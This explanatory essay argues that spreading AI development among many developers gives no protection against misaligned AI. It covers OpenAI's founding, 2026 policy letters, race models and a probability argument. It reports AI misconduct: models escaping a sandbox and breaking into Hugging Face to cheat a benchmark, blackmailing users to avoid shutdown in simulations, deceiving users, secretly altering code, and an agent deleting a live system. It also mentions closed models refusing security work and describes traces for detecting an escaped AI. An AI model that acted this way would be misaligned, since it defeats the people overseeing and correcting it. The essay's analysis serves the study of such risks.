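# Why decentralized AI development offers no protection against misaligned AI

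## What the dispute is about and where it began

Decentralized AI development means that many independent developers build advanced AI and no single body decides what they build. Some technologists argue that this is safer because no company or government can use AI to rule over everyone else if many people have it. Many AI safety advocates accept this argument but object that an AI system could also act on aims nobody meant it to have, and that sharing AI more evenly among people does nothing to change those aims. Many competing developers may even be more likely than a few to build such a system. Defenders of decentralization respond that many different AI systems would keep one another in check.

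### Two dangers

One danger is that people use AI to dominate other people. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, described such a case in a statement the company published in July 2026. In his example, the Chinese state secretly trains a model and gives it only to the army, for drones, and to the security ministry, for surveillance and repression. The danger comes from the model's owners, because the model does exactly what they want.

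The other danger is an AI that no one controls. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports a small example from the same month, with no thief or spy involved. While trying to cheat on a benchmark, a standardized test of ability, models belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke out of a sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment that should have held them during the test. They exploited a flaw that the software's makers did not yet know about and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download.

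Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers and users intend. A misaligned system pursues other aims. Misalignment can have a simple cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risk, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fitted its training but wasn't the one the researchers intended.

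Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits the term to cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The Hugging Face break-in fell well short of that, since the company was soon going through the attack logs. To cause a loss of control, a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report's judgement that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind dates from February 2026, five months before the break-in.

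The two dangers can overlap. A person could deliberately order an AI system to escape human control, out of malice or from a belief that AI ought to be free. But typically only the first danger comes from a person whom others can oppose, bargain with or vote out.

### Three meanings of "decentralized"

People use "decentralized" for at least three arrangements, and some of the dispute comes from switching between these meanings. It can mean that many developers each train their own frontier models, the most capable models of their time, with nobody coordinating them. It can also mean that developers release their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone may download, run and retrain the models. A company can fix a closed model for all its users at once, but it can't undo an open release, because nobody can recall the copies. Finally, it can mean that a great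 many people and firms own and control the AI they use, whoever trained it.

In practice, one of these arrangements can exist without the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a world of open weights and very wide use could still have only a handful of developers at the frontier. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has followed the dispute since 2015, came to see openness as less alarming for this reason. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, he recalled that he and other early critics had expected AI to take the form of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone with a copy to become a frontier lab. Instead, he wrote, people with an open model can "use it but not improve upon it". That is a little too strong, because they can retrain it, and Alexander notes that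 retraining can undo good behaviour the original developer trained into it. But downloading a model doesn't give them the computing power needed to build a stronger one.

Advocates of decentralization today mostly mean open weights and widespread use, while people who warn about loss of control think first of many developers racing at the frontier, each giving up caution for speed because it fears being overtaken. Some of them also worry about open weights, because a developer cannot keep a model aligned once others start modifying it.

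### OpenAI's founding

In December 2015 people did not yet separate the three meanings. That month a group of engineers and investors founded OpenAI as a non-profit research company, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges. Its founding announcement (OpenAI, 2015) called for AI to be "an extension of individual human wills" and to be widely shared. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted that sentence with the words "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", but the version on OpenAI's site today lacks the word "safely". The announcement also warned of the damage that human-level AI could do "if built or used incorrectly", which covers both dangers.

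The founders had discussed this beforehand. *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) quotes an account of one of their dinners, in which they asked whether the world would be safer with a few AI systems under big corporations or with many independent ones. They settled on many, "providing checks and balances on each other". They reasoned that independent AI "bots" would band together against bad bots, as people band together against evildoers.

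Musk and Altman then made the case in public, in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy. Alexander (2015) quotes the main exchange in *Should AI Be Open?*, an early attack on the plan. Musk described two schools of thought, one favouring many AIs and the other a small number, and said, "We think probably many is good." Altman preferred AI in everyone's hands to "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". Levy asked whether OpenAI would be empowering a Dr. Evil who used its work.

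Musk called it an excellent question that the founders had debated. Altman answered with the analogy from the dinner. He said that most humans are good and collectively contain the bad ones, and that in the same way "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He thought this was far more likely to end well than a world with one AI a billion times more powerful than anything else. In that world, he said, nothing could counteract the AI if Dr. Evil got hold of it, or if it "goes off the rails".

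The founders considered both misalignment, where an AI itself goes off the rails, and misuse, where an AI is in bad hands, and they offered the same remedy for both. Altman expected it to work against Dr. Evil because good people outnumber bad ones. In the exchange that Alexander quotes, Altman gave no separate reason why it would work against a misaligned AI. He assumed that the other AIs would be on the right side.

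The objection reached Musk within weeks. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab DeepMind, sent him Alexander's essay in an email that Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces from court records. Hassabis wrote that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for safety and might well make the world more dangerous. He was not neutral, since Altman had told Levy that Google should not have AI to itself. But OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, took the argument seriously enough to restate it.

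Sutskever's version of the argument assumes a fast takeoff, meaning a fast passage from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI. If a safe AI is also harder to build than an unsafe one, then a lab that publishes everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build an unsafe one. Sutskever did not contest this. He proposed that OpenAI become less open as it got closer to building AI, but share its science in the meantime because that helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". So three weeks after the founding, two of the founders had privately agreed that openness should have a limit, and the reason they discussed was the risk of someone building an unsafe AI. OpenAI (2024) published the exchange eight years later, during a lawsuit that Musk had brought, to show that the "Open" in its name had meant shared benefits and was never a promise to share the science.

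### The charge and the reply

Advocates of decentralization accuse the safety side of concentrating power. Most proposals for keeping AI under control give somebody the authority to decide who may build or release it, through compulsory tests, limits on open weights or control over the supply of chips. Each proposal, they argue, leaves fewer people in command of a very powerful technology, and those are the people who could use it to dominate everyone else. Alexander, who does not share the conclusion, described the stakes on Astral Codex Ten as "free yeomen vs. corporate serfs". A blunter accusation is that companies selling access to closed models talk about safety to keep out cheaper rivals.

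Safety advocates reply that dividing AI among many people stops any one of them from overpowering the others but does not restrain a misaligned AI, because no person controls it. If many developers race one another, somebody is also more likely to build such an AI.

This reply does not refute the charge. One can believe both that centralized control of AI would gravely threaten liberty and that decentralization does not protect against misaligned AI. The two claims concern different dangers, and a policy that reduces one danger may increase the other.

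### The open-weights letter of 2026

In the summer of 2026 the argument returned as a question of American policy. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the episode to Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models. Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, 25 companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation, responded with an open letter opposing "premature restrictions" on open models (Nvidia, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signers by 2 August, and Microsoft gives the final number as more than 270.

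The signers argue that competition keeps the gains of AI from being "concentrated in a few hands", and that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They add that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength. They admit that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But the adversaries in the letter are human. The signers never mention alignment or a model that acts against everyone's wishes, and come closest when they say that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

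Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign the letter. In a separate statement published on 27 July, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he agreed with the signers that such models widen access and strengthen competition. He asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed, tighter control of chip sales to China, and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. But he did not share the signers' confidence that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He suggested that an attacker with a capable model might quickly weaponize a pandemic-level virus, while the defence would need years.

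Even in this statement, Amodei's primary concern is authoritarian governments. He mentions "serious alignment problems" only as part of his secondary concern, alongside cyberattacks and biological attacks. According to Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, most AI safety organizations stayed neutral on open weights, although supporters of the letter suspected them of leading the opposition. The public dispute of 2026 was therefore mainly about misuse, markets and China.

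Commercial interest partly explains who took which side. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, so it benefits from every additional model, while Anthropic makes its money by selling access to models that it alone holds. But Google and OpenAI also sell mostly closed models, and they signed. The Hugging Face break-in gave both sides evidence. It showed how AI systems can get loose, but when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, the commercial closed models refused the work on security grounds, and the company turned to open models that it could run itself, as Axios reported.

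A second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed four days later and came closer to the older worry. According to Willison, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies used it to ask the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were concerned about competitive pressure while AI was speeding up AI research. Amodei and Sutskever signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, which had just signed the open-weights letter. The two letters don't contradict each other, because the July 24 letter concerns who may hold and alter a model, while *Pacing the Frontier* concerns how fast a few rivals build the next one.

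### Where the two sides part

With misuse set aside, two positions remain. One is that a misaligned AI escapes the checks that work among people, so decentralized development offers no protection against it and a race makes matters worse. The other is that decentralization does protect, because a misaligned AI would be among many other AI systems of similar strength, most of them working for people, which would help notice and stop it. This second position adapts Altman's answer to Levy, with AI systems instead of people as the law-abiding majority.

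The two camps disagree on four questions. The first is whether AI systems from different developers fail alike. Systems that share data and training methods may also share faults, which would make them a poor check on one another. The second is whether other systems would expose a misaligned one or collude with it against the people they are meant to serve. The third is whether defenders with reliable AI could contain a misaligned system, or whether attack is so much easier than defense that a single failure is enough to defeat them. The fourth, which underlies the others, is how hard alignment is. If it is fairly easy, most systems will be sound and the occasional misaligned one will face many opponents, but if it is very hard, those opponents may be misaligned too. Alexander maintains on Astral Codex Ten that nobody currently knows how to align AI.

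## Why checks among people do not reach an AI that no one controls

People who want to distribute power over AI widely often take constitutional government as their model. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, attributes the 250 years of success of the United States to its checks and balances, and not to the virtue or brilliance of its presidents. On this view, no party, including the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence. A forum post, *Preventing the apocalypse with power distribution theory*, explains why the model seems to suit AI well. Modern governments already assume that people make mistakes, that their values drift and that nobody deserves unchecked authority. Veto points and rival institutions restrain people without requiring anyone to be trustworthy, because competing interests cancel out. Institutions that restrain untrustworthy people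 might then restrain untrustworthy AI as well.

Safety advocates answer that these institutions depend on conditions that a misaligned AI may not meet, but they have to show this for each condition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentrated power to explain why the available means of correction would fail. The same requirement is fair for people who predict catastrophe from misaligned AI in a world of many developers.

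### What checks and balances rely on

Checks among people depend on an identifiable person who holds power. A judge can order a director to stop, and voters can dismiss a president. In a loss of control, no such person exists because the AI is "outside of anyone's control", as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) puts it. A judge can still order the system's legal owner to switch it off, but the owner can't do it.

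This limits what proposals for AI checks and balances can achieve. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) suggests that anyone who deploys AI should owe a duty to the people it affects, much as company directors owe one to shareholders, and that independent bodies with subpoena power should audit AI systems. It also counts competition between open-source, public and private models as a check. These measures could make developers more careful before anything goes wrong. Once a developer has lost control of an AI, a subpoena can still produce documents and testimony, but it doesn't stop the AI.

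Checks also work by deterrence. Someone planning a coup has to weigh prison or death against the chance of success. The threat of being shut down could affect an AI too, since it couldn't then pursue its aims, but this gives it a reason to resist or hide as well as a reason to comply. In simulations by Anthropic, models from across the industry would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. Researchers designed those scenarios, so the results show what models can do, not how often they would do it. Threatening the owner with fines is more promising, but only while the owner can still direct the system. Even then, an owner who believes the system is safe sees little reason to fear the penalty.

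Checks on the powerful also depend on other people being able to see what they are doing. Human plots need soldiers, clerks and bankers, some of whom will talk. An AI that can run many copies of itself may be able to act with far fewer people knowing. Human observers have done fairly well so far. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which AI agents acted clearly against a user's intention. Twenty-five involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. In these 44 cases, no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence in its logs, but the catalogue can only contain incidents that somebody noticed. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which studied internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concludes that agents there plausibly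 had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

Courts and legislatures are also slow, partly on purpose, and the forum post lists "intentional inefficiency" among the safeguards. Slowness protects people when they can undo a mistake later, but otherwise it is a handicap. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, point out that the EU's AI Act gives companies 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident, but emergency responders may need the information within hours or even minutes.

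Finally, people are roughly equal in strength. Any individual can be stopped if enough others combine against them, and even a dictator depends on other people to carry out orders. A far superhuman AI might not depend on people at all. Spreading AI among more owners makes people more equal to one another, but it doesn't make them equal to an AI that none of them controls. Defenders of decentralization look to other AI systems to supply the strength people lack, but that would be a check among AI systems, not among people.

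If an AI is misaligned and its owner can't direct it, there is nobody to give orders to, and perhaps nobody to deter, however weak the AI is. The other conditions, visibility, time and relative strength, depend on how capable it is. People can handle a misaligned system of modest ability because they can see what it does, have time to react and are stronger than it is. The safety advocates' argument is therefore about AI that can hide well, act faster than institutions respond, or overpower the people trying to stop it.

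### Alexander's bomb and Dr. Amoral

Scott Alexander's 2015 essay, *Should AI Be Open?*, is an early version of this argument. It opens with a parable in which a group of elites around 1920 foresees the atomic bomb and fears that the first country to own one will rule the world. Because a bomb needs uranium, which is so scarce that one country could corner the supply, their physicists invent a bomb that needs none and that anyone can build from parts of a Model T engine. However, a builder who makes a mistake will usually blow up the whole hemisphere. The elites declare that they have prevented a monopoly and send instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

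The plan achieves its aim, since no country gets a monopoly. Households might even deter one another from using their bombs on purpose, but that wouldn't prevent the explosions, which are accidents. Alexander stipulates that a bomb built slightly wrong will usually go off, that a single such accident is enough to destroy half the world, and that any household can build a bomb. He and OpenAI's founders disagreed about whether AI resembles such a bomb, so the parable assumes what is in dispute. The stipulation about households has held up poorly, as he acknowledged on Astral Codex Ten in 2026, because downloading a model does not turn its user into a frontier lab.

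Altman claimed that having many AIs would keep a Dr. Evil in check. Alexander replied that if Dr. Evil managed to use a superintelligent AI, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because it would mean that somebody could control such an AI. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he proposed a different contest, between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, so he tests his own for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about that and wants to finish first.

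Skipping the tests saves years, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped for an unfair race, in which all the best researchers joined Dr. Good, but open publication removes that advantage. Dr. Good may discover the basic principles of AI and wisely hold off on building anything, but if he publishes them, Dr. Amoral can download the plans and run them on a supercomputer. The speed of AI development then depends on "the most careless person in the world."

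Replacing Dr. Evil with Dr. Amoral changes which checks could work. Others may discover Dr. Evil's bad intentions, but Dr. Amoral neither intends nor expects harm, so laws against malicious use do not apply to him and the threat of punishment after a catastrophe would hardly deter him. He is still a person with a laboratory and a supercomputer, though, so a law requiring safety tests before he switched the system on could stop him. The story is therefore a clearer argument against publishing everything than against human checks in general.

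### Fast takeoff and hard control

In a slightly different version of the essay republished by the Future of Life Institute, Alexander called a fast takeoff and a hard control problem "two assumptions that a lot of people think make sense". He supported the first with an argument from evolution. By his figures, it took twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but only tens of thousands of years to get from spears to nuclear weapons. If nearly all the practical differences in intelligence lie within such a narrow band, developers might cross it quickly, perhaps by adding little more than hardware.

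Alexander's example of a fast takeoff was an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, and started building a ring around the sun. AI has since helped prove the hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November 2026, after working with Anthropic's model Claude. But models had been visibly improving for years before that. OpenAI had also released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, another famous one, in September, so no single company was far ahead of all the others. This is evidence against the sudden jump he described, but it doesn't rule out a much faster takeoff from here on, especially if AI takes over more of AI research.

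The second assumption is that a very powerful AI would be hard to correct. When Google Maps directed people to drive off a cliff, Alexander wrote, Google quietly patched the program. An AI more powerful than its makers might prevent such a patch. It might understand that they had intended something else and still keep its aims. In his comparison, if aliens arrived and announced that they had created humans and had meant them to eat their own children, people would fight the aliens rather than accept the correction.

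The assumptions that takeoff will be fast and that control will be hard support each other. If AI goes from cow-level ability to far beyond human ability in a month, developers have almost no time to test the systems in between. They also learn little from testing the weak system about the strong one, which has many more ways to cause trouble. A slower takeoff would therefore also make control easier.

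If both assumptions are false, AI improves slowly and does what its makers want. Alexander accepted that OpenAI's plan made the most sense in this case. Many people would have AI of about equal strength, and the remaining worry would be who controls it, which decentralization addresses. If AI improves quickly but is easy to control, openness still fails, though misalignment is no longer the reason. There would be too little time for everyone to get their own AI, and the first person to have one might overpower the government before it could respond. Alexander wrote that in that case "we actually do have to worry about Dr. Evil" and shouldn't give him the research.

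He said least about a slow takeoff with a hard control problem, although events since 2015 look most like this case. Misaligned systems then appear while people can still study and correct them, so human checks can have some effect. The outcome depends largely on whether the lessons carry over to stronger systems and whether developers stop to apply them. The argument assumes a hard control problem, because otherwise misaligned AI is not much of a danger. It needs a fast takeoff only for its most extreme conclusion, that human checks would come too late to matter.

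Alexander was less convincing on the benefits of openness. He expected the government to break up any company that monopolized AI, and he argued that a company could outgrow the government only in a fast takeoff, where OpenAI's plan fails anyway. He said little about the danger of the government itself monopolizing AI, remarking only that the United States had mostly failed to press its advantage while it alone had nuclear weapons. He wrote that a secret takeover by Google was not comparable to the likely destruction of the human race. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, described disagreement about openness within the safety community and thought many people were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to build such AI.

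### What people can still detect

Independent observers may notice that something is wrong long before an AI escapes control, and perhaps for some time afterwards. Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested how much outsiders can see without legal powers or special access to AI companies. They searched more than 183,000 transcripts of AI sessions that users had posted on X for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Between October 2025 and March 2026 they found 698 incidents, none of them catastrophic, with clear evidence of scheming or of related behaviour, such as getting round safeguards or lying to users. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing public interest probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Eastern Eye reported that the Loss of Control Observatory, a British monitoring project, recorded more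 than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June.

Publicity can also lead a company to fix its AI. Shaffer Shane and colleagues recount how reports on X about an AI agent made by the software company Replit drew so much attention that Replit had to update it. But users can post only what they have noticed, so if an AI hid its conduct successfully, nobody would have a suspicious transcript to share.

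Other institutions also bring problems to light. In a later set of simulations, Anthropic found and published cases in which AI agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud and coached people to disclose confidential information. The lawsuit between Musk and Altman put the founders' private emails about the risks of openness on the public record, where journalists and newsletters such as Internal Tech Emails could find them. Hugging Face itself discovered the July 2026 break-in.

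Most of this protection comes from having many people watch AI rather than having many people build it. A single developer could admit dozens of independent inspectors, and having many developers doesn't guarantee that any of them will. Having several developers does help, because rivals have a motive to expose one another's failures and outside researchers can compare their models. But competition also gives each company a commercial reason not to disclose its own failures.

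Developers can share safety methods without releasing the models they test. Alexander's objection to openness is much weaker when applied to sharing these methods. Having Dr. Good's safety tests does little to help Dr. Amoral finish sooner, and he might run them.

An escaped AI would also need things that people own, such as computers to run on and money or stolen accounts to pay for them. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier research and interviewed 14 experts, and identified twelve traces such an AI might leave. They argue that the most reliable place to look is the network traffic to companies that run AI models, because a highly capable agent must currently send each step of its reasoning through one of a few large cloud providers. Odd bills and unexplained purchases of computing power could also be clues.

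This check works because computing power is concentrated. Bollinger and colleagues warn that outsiders can see less as AI moves from the cloud to users' own machines, and open weights make that move possible. This kind of decentralization would weaken one of the better ways to find an escaped AI. They conclude that even now, public information alone cannot reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because many of the most useful records belong to private companies. They also had no confirmed case to test their methods on.

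The AI's need for human help is also an uncertain safeguard, because people may help it without realizing it. Bollinger and colleagues found that as AI agents prove useful, their operators check them less carefully and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. An AI in that position has no need to escape. In December 2025, an Amazon Web Services coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live system, which took the service down for 13 hours. An outage is hard to miss, but people might take much longer to react if an agent with the same access did its damage quietly.

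### "Nothing" and "not enough"

The evidence suggests that human checks help somewhat against misaligned AI. They can make developers more careful, they have exposed hundreds of failures, and at least one company corrected its product under public pressure. The safety advocates' argument supports only the claim that these checks are not enough. They become less reliable as AI gets better at hiding, acts faster and depends less on people, and nobody has tried them against a system that does all three well.

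"No protection" is accurate in the narrower sense that giving more people their own AI does not give any of them control over a system that nobody can direct. In the cases above, the help came from observation, testing and pressure on companies, which a society can have with few developers or many.

Human checks can be valuable and still not be enough. Suppose they catch nine out of ten dangerous failures. That would be excellent against fraud, because a society can survive the tenth case and punish the culprit afterwards. But if the tenth case is an irreversible loss of control over an AI, people can't try again, so their safety depends on how often developers take the risk.

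## How the number of developers changes the risk

Safety advocates argue that having more developers makes a misaligned AI more likely in two ways. Each developer is another chance for something to go wrong, even if all of them are careful, and competition makes all of them less careful. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) treats these separately, listing uncoordinated development as one way that someone could deploy a dangerously misaligned AI and unsafe development races as a hazardous social condition. The distinction matters because a law against cutting corners on safety would address the racing but wouldn't reduce the number of attempts.

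### Drawing from an urn

The argument about the number of attempts appears in the discussion of *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, a post by Davidson and Hadshar that the research organization Forethought released in December 2024. They considered whether the United States should merge its projects to build AGI, or shut down all but the leading one. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that does at least as well as people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Their best guess was that a single project would probably be worse, because it would concentrate power, but they thought nobody should be confident either way.

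One commenter replied with an argument that had been missed, which compares AI development to drawing balls from an urn. Each ball is an AI that somebody could build, either aligned or misaligned, and a developer cannot be sure which kind it is drawing. More projects draw more balls, which makes it more likely that at least one is misaligned. The commenter left the proportions open because they depend on how good alignment research is, but advised improving them and drawing as few balls as possible. Ideally, one careful process would inspect each ball and use any aligned AI for alignment research before anyone drew again.

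The arithmetic is simple. Let p be the probability that any one developer builds a misaligned AI, and n the number of developers. One developer avoids it with probability 1 − p. If the developers' results are independent, all n avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one of them builds a misaligned AI is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 5%, the overall risk is 5% with one developer, 14% with three, 23% with five and 40% with ten. If racing makes everyone hastier and doubles p to 10%, the overall risk with five developers rises to 41%. About half of the increase from 5% to 41% comes from having more developers, and the rest comes from their haste.

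| Developers | p = 5% | p = 10% | p = 50% in a tenth of possible worlds, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 27% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% | 10% |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows p. Davidson and Hadshar said only that they put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, lower than many others do.

By the same formula, a merger can also raise the risk. Five developers who each run a 1% risk are together about as dangerous as one that runs a 5% risk, and five that each run a 5% risk are about as dangerous as one that runs a 23% risk. A merger therefore reduces the risk only if the merged project isn't much more careless than the companies it replaces. Another commenter feared that an American government project started under President Trump would be that careless, because it would be given to somebody who neither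 understood the dangers nor cared about them.

The first commenter applied the same reasoning to theft. Suppose a spy has a 50% chance of stealing a single central project's model. With three projects, the spy has to divide the effort, so the chance of stealing each model might fall to 33%, but the chance of stealing at least one would be 70%. Davidson and Hadshar agreed that a single project would be harder to steal from, but expected it to provoke more serious attacks, and sooner, so they were unsure whether centralizing would reduce the overall risk of theft.

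### What the formula assumes

Strictly, n should count AI systems, not companies. A single developer that trains a more capable model every few months keeps drawing from the urn. Downloading a copy of an existing model doesn't add a draw, though retraining it in a way that changes its aims might. Having many developers increases n because more of them are drawing and nobody has the authority to tell them all to stop.

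The formula gives the probability that somebody builds a misaligned AI, which equals the probability of catastrophe only if one such AI is enough to cause it. The commenter thought one probably was, because humans die easily and threats to their families could extort a great deal from them. Some new technologies, such as engineered pathogens, also seem to help attackers more than defenders. The commenter admitted that killing everyone with current technology would be pretty hard, but thought that an AI could take power by extortion alone. If only one misaligned AI in ten led to catastrophe, the risk from five developers would fall from 23% to about 2.5%. The urn argument therefore relies heavily on a claim about attack and defence that the formula doesn't support.

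The other assumption is that developers fail independently. Developers use similar methods, so alignment may turn out to be easy for all of them or hard for all of them. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the common methods are badly flawed, and that each developer then has a 50% chance of building a misaligned AI but otherwise has none. The overall risk from a single developer is still 5%, but the risk that at least one of five builds a misaligned AI is 9.7%, compared with 23% under independence. The risk can't exceed 10% however many developers join, because that is the chance that the methods are flawed. If all developers always succeeded or failed together, five would carry the same risk as one.

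The commenter claimed only that the draws are "somewhat independent", and how correlated failures are is an empirical question. The more AI systems share the same faults, the less an extra developer adds to the risk. But safety advocates also rely on shared faults when they argue that AI systems would be poor checks on one another. They can make both points at once only if failures are partly correlated, and then each point is weaker than it first appears.

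The formula also leaves out speed. A third commenter on the post thought the most important effect of a single project would be to slow AI progress massively, leaving more time to solve alignment. The commenter cited nuclear fusion, saying that advocates of one large type of reactor had won most of the funding for half a century and left other designs short of money. Others answered that fusion had mainly lacked the necessary materials and electronics. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, is a poor guide because almost nobody in the West had been working on a bomb before it. Davidson and Hadshar had written that a merger could slow the United States down through bureaucracy and reduced innovation, though pooling all the computing power might speed it up. One of them added that this kind of slowness also makes a project less competent, and that reducing the risk depends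 on competent work.

### How developers choose their caution

So far p has been a fixed number, or one that racing doubles by assumption. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how competitors would choose their own level of risk.

"Racing to the Precipice" models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, where whoever finishes first determines the outcome for everyone. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of caution s between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while for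 a team with e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, that enmity is 1, and that the leader is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up. If the leader took full precautions, the runner-up could overtake it by reducing its own precautions to slightly less than 0.8. The runner-up would gain from doing this, because it values a victory that is almost 80% safe far more than losing. The leader is secure only when it has cut its precautions to 0.2, because the runner-up could then overtake it only by taking none at all. So the most capable team wins, and its AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

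In general, the leader can choose a caution level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity were 0.5, the same leader could choose a caution level of 0.4, and the risk would fall to 60%. A bigger lead also lowers the risk by allowing more caution. Davidson and Hadshar cared about the distance between the United States and China for this reason, because a country that is well ahead can stop for safety work when it matters most, between human-level and superintelligent AI. They warned that merging American projects to gain such a lead might backfire, since China could respond by speeding up its own work or trying harder to steal American models.

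More teams make the race closer. With μ and e both set to 1, the average lead falls from a third with two teams to a sixth with five, so the average risk of disaster rises from 67% to 83%. Knowing the teams' capabilities also raises the risk, because a team that knows it is just behind can see how little caution it would have to give up to win. If no team knew anyone's capability, including its own, the risks in the same setting would be 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

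However, extra teams sometimes reduce the risk. Suppose each team knows only its own capability, enmity is still 1, and μ is 10, so that skill matters much more than skimping on safety. Very capable teams can then choose full caution, and the best of five teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two. The risk of disaster falls from about 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. But if the teams could see one another's capabilities, going from two to five would raise the risk from about 10% to 22%. Frontier developers publish benchmark scores and sell their models to the public, so they are closer to the second situation.

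The useful result is the direction of each effect. These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured capability, caution or enmity on such scales. The model also separates the effect of racing from the urn argument. Only one AI is ever built in the model, so additional teams affect how dangerous that one draw is without adding more draws.

The most doubtful assumption may be that caution always slows development. Some alignment work improves the product, since customers want software that does what they ask. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expected some "races to the top", in which companies examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. That last condition is hard to meet, because a badly misaligned AI might behave perfectly well in everyday use.

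The urn commenter returned to this point after several companies released models that, in the commenter's words, "blatantly lie". Many customers, including the commenter, switched to these models anyway because they were more capable. Companies do respond to some faults that users notice. OpenAI, for example, withdrew an update that had made another model too flattering. The commenter considered all this a small to medium amount of evidence against relying on customers. One of the post's authors agreed, but doubted that an ordinary government-led project would do much better.

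### The unilateralist's curse

People sometimes confuse the urn argument with the unilateralist's curse, a problem that arises when several well-meaning parties can each take the same step alone, so the most optimistic one decides for everyone. Suppose five laboratories have built nearly identical AI systems, and launching any of them would be a disaster. Each laboratory studies the question honestly but has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a launch is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one launches is 41%.

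That is the same figure as for five developers with a 10% risk each, but the cause is different. As the urn commenter explained, the curse comes from differences in what people believe about an action. In the urn argument, everyone may agree on the risk and may even be right about it. If five laboratories all correctly see a 5% risk and all go ahead, none has misjudged it, but together they have still taken that risk five times.

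The remedies differ too. Laboratories can largely escape the curse without any of them closing if they share their evidence and agree to launch only when most of them think launching is safe. Such an agreement wouldn't prevent a gamble that most of them were willing to take.

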